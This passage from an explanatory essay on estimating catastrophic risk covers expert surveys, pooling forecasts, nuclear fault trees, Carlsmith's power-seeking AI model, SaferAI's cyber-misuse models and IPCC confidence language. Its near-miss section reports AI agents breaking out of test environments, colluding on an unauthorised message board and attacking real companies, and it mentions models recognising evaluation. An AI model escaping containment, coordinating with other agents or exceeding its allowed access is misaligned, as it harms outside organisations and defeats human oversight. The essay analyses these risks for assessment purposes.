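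The main scenario assumed that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. In that scenario, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that could do mass harm by, for example, deceiving people, designing weapons or attacking computer networks. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, this estimate fell to 12%, but the average was still at least 5% for every risk.

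"Catastrophic" has an unusually broad meaning here. It covers any outcome that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that. The team also acknowledges that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since lasting authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

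The threshold makes a large difference. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance that, by 2030, AI would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. This is far below 21.5%, but the tournament required 800 times as many deaths. If AI disasters had the same tail as the epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb studied, one that killed 800 million people would be about 48 times less likely than one that killed a million, which would turn 21.5% into about 0.45%. There is no particular reason to expect AI disasters to follow that pattern, and many of the 272 experts may have been thinking of financial damage rather than deaths, so the calculation shows only that the two panels may disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

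Saeri and colleagues chose AI risk specialists over forecasters with a track record because they wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart. They recognise that these specialists may be more worried than other experts. Participants could nominate themselves, and they rated only the areas they knew, which may be the areas that especially concerned them. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. The published range around the 21.5% figure, from 16.9 to 26.4%, reflects variation among respondents and does not correct for any difference between them and the people who did not respond.

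The response format may also have raised the estimates. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes can easily put five in the last one to mean "unlikely", whereas a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes several decimal places to enter. This might help explain why no risk fell below 5%, even with mitigation.

It would also be wrong to add the risks together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The team did not ask for the probability of at least one, and warns that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories overlap too, since an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong to two of them.

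Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% is only a convenient threshold for comparing the risks. Small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. They still argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because engineers and regulators can often check the probabilities they use against tests and past failures. The results are better evidence of what worries AI risk specialists than of how often to expect a catastrophe.

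### How to combine very different estimates

Saeri and colleagues published the panel's means, while the tournament's organisers published medians. When estimates differ by factors of thousands, this choice can greatly change the result. If five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, their arithmetic mean is 11.2% and their median is 1%.

Another option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 50% is 1 and 1% is about 0.0101. With n forecasters, the pooled odds are

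O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). The five estimates give odds of 0.0088 and a probability of 0.9%. The table shows how each rule responds when one person changes their mind.

| Rule | Original estimates | Highest falls from 50% to 20% | Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
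| Geometric mean of odds | 0.87% | 0.66% | 0.35% |

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if exactly one of the five has the right model and each is equally likely to be that person. The chance of catastrophe is then the sum of one-fifth of each estimate. About 89% of the result comes from the person who said 50%, so how far to trust the mean depends on how strong the case is for taking that person seriously. A planner who cares about expected loss might accept this, because ignoring the pessimist would lead to very large losses if the pessimist were right.

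Taking the median of a group's forecasts ignores how far the highest and lowest are from the middle. This protects the result from a single careless or dishonest answer, but it can also ignore good evidence. If the median is 1% and a forecaster who said 50% finds excellent evidence and moves to 99%, the median stays at 1%.

Pooling answers by the geometric mean of odds assumes that they are noisy estimates of one quantity, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. One advantage is that if everyone learns something that triples their odds, the pooled odds also triple, so it makes no difference whether people update before or after pooling. The method's weakness is its sensitivity to very low answers. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled odds zero, and an answer of one in a billion can have a large effect even if the person who gave it merely meant "no".

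All three rules go wrong when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Each would then estimate about 9%, and every rule in the table would give a combined forecast of about 9%. Someone who had seen both pieces would estimate just over 50%. Forecasters therefore need to share their reasons before anyone combines their estimates.

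In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but argues that an average is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the discussion of the essay's forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

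Whichever rule assessors use, they should publish the individual estimates with the result. A pooled 1% could come from five people who all said 1% or from the five above. Five people who agree may have little left to discuss, but if one of them said 50%, somebody should find out why. Real panels can be even more divided. The forum analysis *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* used the tournament's data and left out forecasts of exactly zero. One in twenty of the remaining forecasts still put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about one in a million or less. The AI experts' median was roughly 30,000 times higher.

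### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late, but point out that governments have to prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasions. They reject the available justifications for assigning a probability to extinction from AI.

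Past frequencies cannot justify an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because AI has never caused anything comparable. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from the few deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear. There is also no theory for calculating the probability, as there is for the path of an asteroid. That leaves the judgement of forecasters, and nobody has shown that skill at predicting elections or prices carries over to unique events decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see the estimates as speculation that looks like measurement. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

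Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. She disclosed that she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus. She sees probabilities as an addition to scenarios and verbal predictions, which policymakers would still need. She is right about accountability for AI progress, and the Olympiad forecasts show how useful a clear failure can be. Accountability helps much less with extinction, since the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and long-term views.

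Another reply is that doubt about a 5% estimate of the risk also applies to a claim that the risk is negligible. A government that declines to act is still relying on a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies avoid part of this problem, but they don't settle whether to adopt a costly measure.

Forecasters' comparisons between risks can also be more reliable than their probability estimates. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide $10,000, the time of 100 researchers, or $50 billion among different global risks. Although the two groups disagreed about probabilities, both gave AI the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' final division of the $50 billion, where nuclear war came first. A funder could learn from these rankings without believing any of the extinction estimates, although the answers also depend on how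 much money each problem already receives.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one should put 3% or 0.38% into a cost-benefit calculation as though it were an accident rate. The two groups' estimates still differed eightfold after four months of debate, which is reason enough even without the effect of asking for odds. But this is a stronger argument against relying on a single number than against asking for one. A government could still check whether it would make the same decision at 0.38% as at 3%, and if so, it wouldn't need to wait for the two groups to agree. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

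## Breaking a catastrophe into steps that can be estimated

A forecaster who gives only a 3% chance of extinction from AI leaves critics with little to examine. If the forecaster divides the catastrophe into steps and gives a probability for each, critics can find the step they disagree about and look for evidence on it. Nuclear engineers adopted this approach in the 1970s, borrowing techniques from the US Defense Department and NASA. Their reactors had never had a major accident, so they estimated the chance of one partly from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which had failed many times.

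### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forwards. It branches on whether each safety system works, until every branch ends in a safe shutdown or an accident. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Faults joined by an "and" gate must all occur to cause the outcome, while any one of the faults joined by an "or" gate is enough.

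Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and a power supply that both need. Each pump fails 1% of the time and the power supply fails 0.01% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. Adding the power supply through an "or" gate gives about a 0.02% chance that cooling fails. The event tree multiplies this by the chance of a burst pipe, which gives a core melt from this cause once in 5 million years.

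The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) broke thousands of possible reactor accidents into steps and estimated their chances. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and about $4 million on it. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate deaths. They put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year across the 100 reactors, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

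The team estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. For a core melt, the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

### The dispute over the error bars

The commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty.

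One reason was common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several parts at once. In the example above, if a maintenance error has a 0.1% chance of disabling both pumps, the chance that cooling fails rises from 0.02% to about 0.12%, even though each pump is almost as reliable as before.

In March 1975, while the team was still at work, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed the problem. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation, and the flames damaged cables serving many safety systems. The operators improvised a way to keep the core cool. Lewis and colleagues thought the study probably handled common causes too optimistically but was too pessimistic in giving no credit for this kind of improvisation. They could not tell which error was larger.

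They also found that many of the inputs rested on too little data and that some of the statistical methods were wrong. The basic structure also left out possibilities, such as a valve that leaks instead of being fully open or closed. Rasmussen's team had thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident path that would change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues replied that no tree can be complete, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed.

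The reviewers still called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. Where data were missing, they suggested mapping the accident paths without assigning a number to each one. One of the seven members, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

According to the American Nuclear Society, the criticism was so intense that the commission partially rejected its own study. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. The study's defenders also accepted much of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor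 of 13.

In March 1979, six months after the review, about half of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, although little radioactivity escaped. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At a melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt over that period is 1.5%, and at 1 in 4,000 it is about 7%. The accident therefore suggests a rate at the upper end of the study's range or above, though one accident is too little evidence to establish the rate.

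The study did better at identifying what might go wrong. It had identified unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this finding.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same kind of multiplication to a catastrophe with no failure records. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* examines whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

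| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
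| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022, Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The table shows how changes to individual steps can raise the total. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and raising the first step to 95% with the others fixed would give 7.5%. But the other steps might change too, because researchers have less time to learn how to control capable AI if it arrives sooner. Raising the third step to 50% as well would give 9.4%.

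The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that long chains of steps tend to make estimates too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of surviving all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination. Someone who survives the first three stages is probably a stronger candidate than they first seemed, so the later probabilities should be higher. People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, and they forget that an outcome can happen in other ways.

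Small underestimates compound when the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but an assessor who cautiously puts each at 85% gets 38%.

People also commonly make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk, because a detailed account of AI taking power, like a detailed climate storyline, can seem more likely than it is. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects for this. An assessor therefore can't tell from the number of steps whether an estimate is too high or too low, but can repeat the calculation with two or three broader steps to see how much the answer changes.

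Carlsmith's 5% also covers only part of the catastrophic risk from AI, since it leaves out deliberate misuse and anything after 2070. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that models covering only some scenarios may effectively give a lower bound on risk. Such a bound is good enough for comparing safety measures, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

### When the steps depend on each other

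Suppose that two steps each have a 10% probability. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. Now suppose that the world is one of two kinds, with equal probability. In the first, safety rules are weak and each step has a 19% chance. In the second, they are strong and each has a 1% chance. Each step still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both is

0.5 × 0.19² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 1.8%.

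The difference grows as the chain gets longer. With five such steps, the probability is 0.001% if they are independent and 0.012%, or 12 times as high, if they share this hidden cause.

Assessors can avoid this error by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, as Carlsmith did. In the two-step example, the first step is evidence that the rules are weak, which raises the probability of the second from 10% to 18.1%, so the probability of both is 10% × 18.1%, or about 1.8%. But an assessor can easily use 10% for both steps, because that is how likely each seems by itself.

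Dependence can also lower a risk. A serious accident with one AI system might lead governments to restrict the others, which would make the next step towards catastrophe less likely.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependence between inputs. One reason is the work involved, since a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Assuming independence is particularly doubtful for AI, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

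### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can also rest on a false assumption or contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A risk report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

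Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Arguments of this kind turn out to be flawed once in 1,000 times, and if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about 1 in 10 million. This is 100 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. A second argument would help much more, provided that it did not share the first one's mistakes.

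Such flaws do occur. In 1954, American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tonnes because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, contributed significantly.

The correction matters less when the published probability is higher. If there were a 10% chance that the Reactor Safety Study was badly flawed, and the chance of a core melt in that case was 1 in 1,000, the overall chance would be about 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. Carlsmith's 5% would rise to only 6% if there were a 20% chance that his argument was flawed and the risk in that case was 10%.

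The formula's weakness is that the argument does not supply P(X|not A). A flawed proof of safety does not make disaster likely, and for an unprecedented experiment the figure is mostly a prior. Some industries can check very small probability estimates against accident records, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes. Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so accident records would eventually reveal a badly wrong calculation.

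### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime is easier to model than a takeover by AI, because attacks happen every day. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, chose it to test a general method for turning AI capabilities into estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The method has six steps:

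1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a form of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline, which is the harm when attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of total harm.

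For each scenario, the expected annual loss is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself estimated in steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one has worked.

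The baselines come from reports by police, security companies and government agencies, mostly covering the few years before criminals used AI widely. These records are incomplete because victims often don't report attacks and failed attacks rarely become known.

The team used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The experts estimated how much an AI would help the attacker if it could solve a particular task and everything easier. They did not see a percentage score. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

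Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave estimates using the IDEA protocol. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert then checked for implausible values.

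The last step is Monte Carlo sampling. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges because people who are pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about others. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 1,000 with a 30% success rate. Their totals are 10 and 300 successful attacks, which average 155. Averaging each factor first would give 550 attacks with a 20% success rate, or 110 successful attacks.

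### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher expected harm than the baseline when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, partly because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Expected harm rose further if AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increases in every scenario, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

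In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell. Some of the simulated experts' reasons suggested that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also identify a cause unrelated to hacking. The simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

This lowers the average because of how the team turns ranges into distributions. For quantities such as losses, the mean is

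(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

Suppose a baseline loss is most likely $200,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $5 million, which gives a mean of about $980,000. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but gives a range of $100,000 to $300,000, the mean falls to $200,000. The model then shows harm falling by 80%, although the expert didn't claim that the typical attack would do less damage. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers.

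The ransomware model for smaller firms allowed a direct comparison between human and simulated experts.

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step succeeds | The reference for comparison | Within 6% of the humans on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers or attempts, and losses | Wide disagreement, which grew with harder tasks | Up to 70% lower than the humans |
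| Increase in total harm | Sometimes more than ten times the simulated figure | Smaller, and sometimes lower for a more capable AI |
| Shape of the result | A heavier tail as AI becomes more capable | No clear pattern |

The human experts' estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. But if simulated experts underestimate quantities in the other eight scenarios too, those results are probably too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises the problem of circularity, since the simulated experts are the same kind of system whose dangers they estimate. Their answers could become less reliable as AI systems get better at recognising when people are evaluating them.

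The models are weakest in the tail. Murray and colleagues expect losses per attack to have a fat tail, but they asked experts for a range around the average and left them to account for rare disasters when estimating it. Each quantity also has a highest possible value, which formally rules out a fat tail, as it did in the ice-sheet elicitation. Murray and colleagues think extreme losses would be better modeled separately, and that decision-makers might prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average.

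The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but thinks they can help with priorities. Using them this way is sensible for comparisons within the ransomware model that has human estimates. Comparisons between scenarios need more caution, because the narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others. The models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards, both of which would tend to make the estimates too high.

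### Finding more scenarios

SaferAI covers a few scenarios in detail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, describes a framework with much wider coverage but coarser estimates. Assessors review an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm the system could cause by being good at something or by being bad at it. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, much as in event tree and fault tree analysis.

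The assessors then place each scenario in a band of probability and a band of severity, which together give one of ten risk levels. As Murray and colleagues describe in their methodology paper, the framework suggests estimating probability as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it).

If these are 50%, 1% and 10%, the result is 0.05%. Because the bands span orders of magnitude, an assessor who thought 2% was a better figure for misuse would often reach the same band. This makes it harder to mistake the result for a precise measurement. However, the bands may not show the effect of a safeguard that halves the risk, which SaferAI's models are designed to detect. The formula also fits deliberate misuse better than loss of control, which can happen without misuse.

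Murray and colleagues warn that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. But a short list can leave out an important one. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. In "Dark Speculation", they propose moving events from the third group to the second by having one team invent detailed catastrophes and a team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The two teams then repeat the process, each learning from the other's results.

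American insurers already do half of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind, so each company can work out which of its policies would pay out.

Keeping the teams separate guards against bias in both. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable may come to think it probable, and an underwriter asked to invent disasters might stick to ones that are easy to price. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism, because a frightening story would have to include a mechanism that outsiders could judge. In their mathematical model, the process improves on relying only on past events, but the model assumes that underwriters can price what they read. Underwriters normally learn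 to do this from claims, and AI catastrophes have not produced any.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses provide some of the missing data because they show that the early steps of a catastrophe can happen. In 1979, after the Lewis review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to study such events systematically. Its analysts take an incident, such as a pump that failed when an operator needed it, and use the event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They count the incident as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

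Assessors can do the same for AI with a simple two-step model. Suppose they expect an AI agent to break out of its test environment once in 50 years, and give this estimate as much weight as one observed breakout in 50 years. They also estimate a 10% chance that a breakout gets past the next safeguard, and give this as much weight as one observed failure in ten trials. The chance of both happening is then about 0.2% a year.

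If three breakouts happen in the next year and the second safeguard holds each time, the estimated rate of breakouts rises to (1 + 3)/(50 + 1), or one in 13 years. The estimated chance that a breakout gets past the safeguard falls slightly, to 1/(10 + 3), or 7.7%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.6% risk of catastrophe a year, three times the original estimate. An assessor who counted only catastrophes would have missed this increase.

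In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

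These incidents should raise estimates for the steps in which AI agents escape a test and attack outside systems. They provide much less evidence about the later steps, such as agents doing harm on a huge scale or people being unable to stop them. They are also weak evidence about how often agents would attack unprompted, since the OpenAI agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise.

The Hugging Face attack also illustrates dependence between failures. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would be expected to join, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to do so. But agents built on the same model can fail in the same way, and here they could also influence one another. Counting each agent as a separate safeguard against the others would have been the same mistake as assuming that one fire could not disable two pumps.

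To turn such incidents into a rate, assessors also need to know how many similar tests passed without trouble. Three breaches in 30 tests would imply a much higher rate than three in 30,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that near misses involving AI are poorly documented.

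## Stating confidence and subjective judgement openly

Where records of failures and near misses are thin, assessors fill the gaps with judgement. Readers can weigh that judgement only if they know how probable the assessor thinks the outcome is, what evidence supports the estimate, and who made it. The IPCC has had written rules for reporting such judgements since its 2001 report.

### The IPCC's two scales

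*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the rules that IPCC authors still used in 2021. The rules separate the probability of an outcome from the quality of the evidence. The likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to words for probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
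| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability bands for terms such as "likely" overlap, so a "likely" outcome might have a probability of 67% or 97%. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer an exact range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give one. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

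The scale is too coarse for most global catastrophes, because every probability below 1% gets the same label. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 0.38% and extinction from a natural pathogen at 0.0018%. Both are "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is about 200 times as probable as the second.

The IPCC's confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", without numbers. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose a confidence level that reflects both. In the IPCC's 2007 report, confidence levels did have numbers, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the newer guidance dropped these definitions. That made the confidence scale easier to tell apart from the likelihood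 scale, but it also means nobody can check whether "high confidence" findings prove correct as often as they should.

Authors choose between the scales according to how much they know.

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the quantity is ambiguous or the process poorly known | Only the state of the evidence and agreement |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
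| An order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, including confidence in the key assumptions |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an outcome | A likelihood, as long as confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, on the same condition |

Authors may leave their confidence in a probability unstated if it is high. "Unlikely" on its own therefore implies that the authors thought their evidence was good. Most global catastrophes belong in the first three rows, where the rules give no probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues do ask authors to report on the tails of distributions, with numbers where possible, because improbable outcomes can matter so much.

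They also advise authors to judge a cause and its effect separately. Scientists might have low confidence that the sea will rise by 2 m this century but high confidence that such a rise would flood a particular city. A single rating for the whole chain would hide the second finding.

### Following a finding back

The guidance requires authors to give a "traceable account" of each key finding by describing, in the chapter text, the evidence behind it and how far that evidence agrees. They can also explain how they combined different lines of evidence and what they assumed.

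The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers, for example, gives a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C for climate sensitivity, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. The statement cites two sections of chapter 7, which assess each line of evidence in turn. Evidence from feedback processes alone gave a very likely range of 2.1 to 7.7 °C. Other evidence, including from past climates, counted against the highest values, so the IPCC lowered the upper limit to 5 °C. The chapter also cites the underlying studies, including the assessment by Sherwood and colleagues.

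A reader can therefore find the probability, most of the evidence and the chapter authors' names. The last step, combining the evidence by judgement, is harder to follow because the chapter does not report the range each author would have chosen alone. Medium confidence in one end of a 90% range is also hard to interpret. It suggests that the chance of exceeding 5 °C might be higher than the range implies, but not by how much.

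Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion, as experts do in the IDEA protocol. Publishing those notes would show readers how much the authors disagreed.

### How readers understand the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's probability terms on members of the public in 24 countries and found that people's interpretations often differed from the official numerical ranges. Interpretations came closer when the numbers appeared next to the words.

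Two phrases can also convey the same probability but draw attention to different things. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested this in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025). They compared negative phrases such as "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends, with positive ones such as "there is a small possibility".

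In the second experiment, 481 UK residents each saw one of these two phrases. They translated it into a percentage, completed a sentence about a flood with a reason why it might or might not happen, and judged whether a scientist who used the phrase agreed with colleagues. They also completed a forecast of sea-level rise by choosing a value from a graph that showed how many climate models projected each amount.

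| Result | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the flood would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no model projected | 60% | 11% |

Participants thought "unlikely" meant a slightly higher probability, yet nearly all explained why the flood would not happen. Misreading the graph does not explain the last row, since the 86% who understood the graph perfectly were as likely as the others to choose an extreme value. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risks, because an assessor who calls a severe outcome "unlikely" may mean that the evidence supports a 20% chance, while readers imagine an outcome that no model projects.

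The fifth experiment compared four ways of telling 802 people about the same IPCC projection.

| Wording | Scientists, out of 100, thought to agree | Readers who focused on its happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

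The wording did not significantly change people's concern about climate change, contrary to the researchers' expectations. It also did not always change how much agreement people perceived. In the sixth experiment, with 872 participants, "unlikely" reduced perceived agreement about warming under low emissions but not under high emissions. Juanchich and colleagues explain this by people's prior expectations. Someone who already expects a lot of warming may reasonably think that a scientist who calls a modest rise "unlikely" disagrees with other scientists.

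They recommend positive phrases for low-probability outcomes that have good evidence behind them. This seems right for a flood warning or a projection of warming. However, their main experiments tested UK residents, and they say further research should test climate scientists and policymakers. Their advice also depends on scientists agreeing. In the fifth experiment, a numerical range made people think 62 out of 100 scientists agreed, compared with 42 for "unlikely". Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI, so if a number had a similar effect in a forecast of that risk, readers would overestimate how much experts agree.

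### Rating the pedigree of a number

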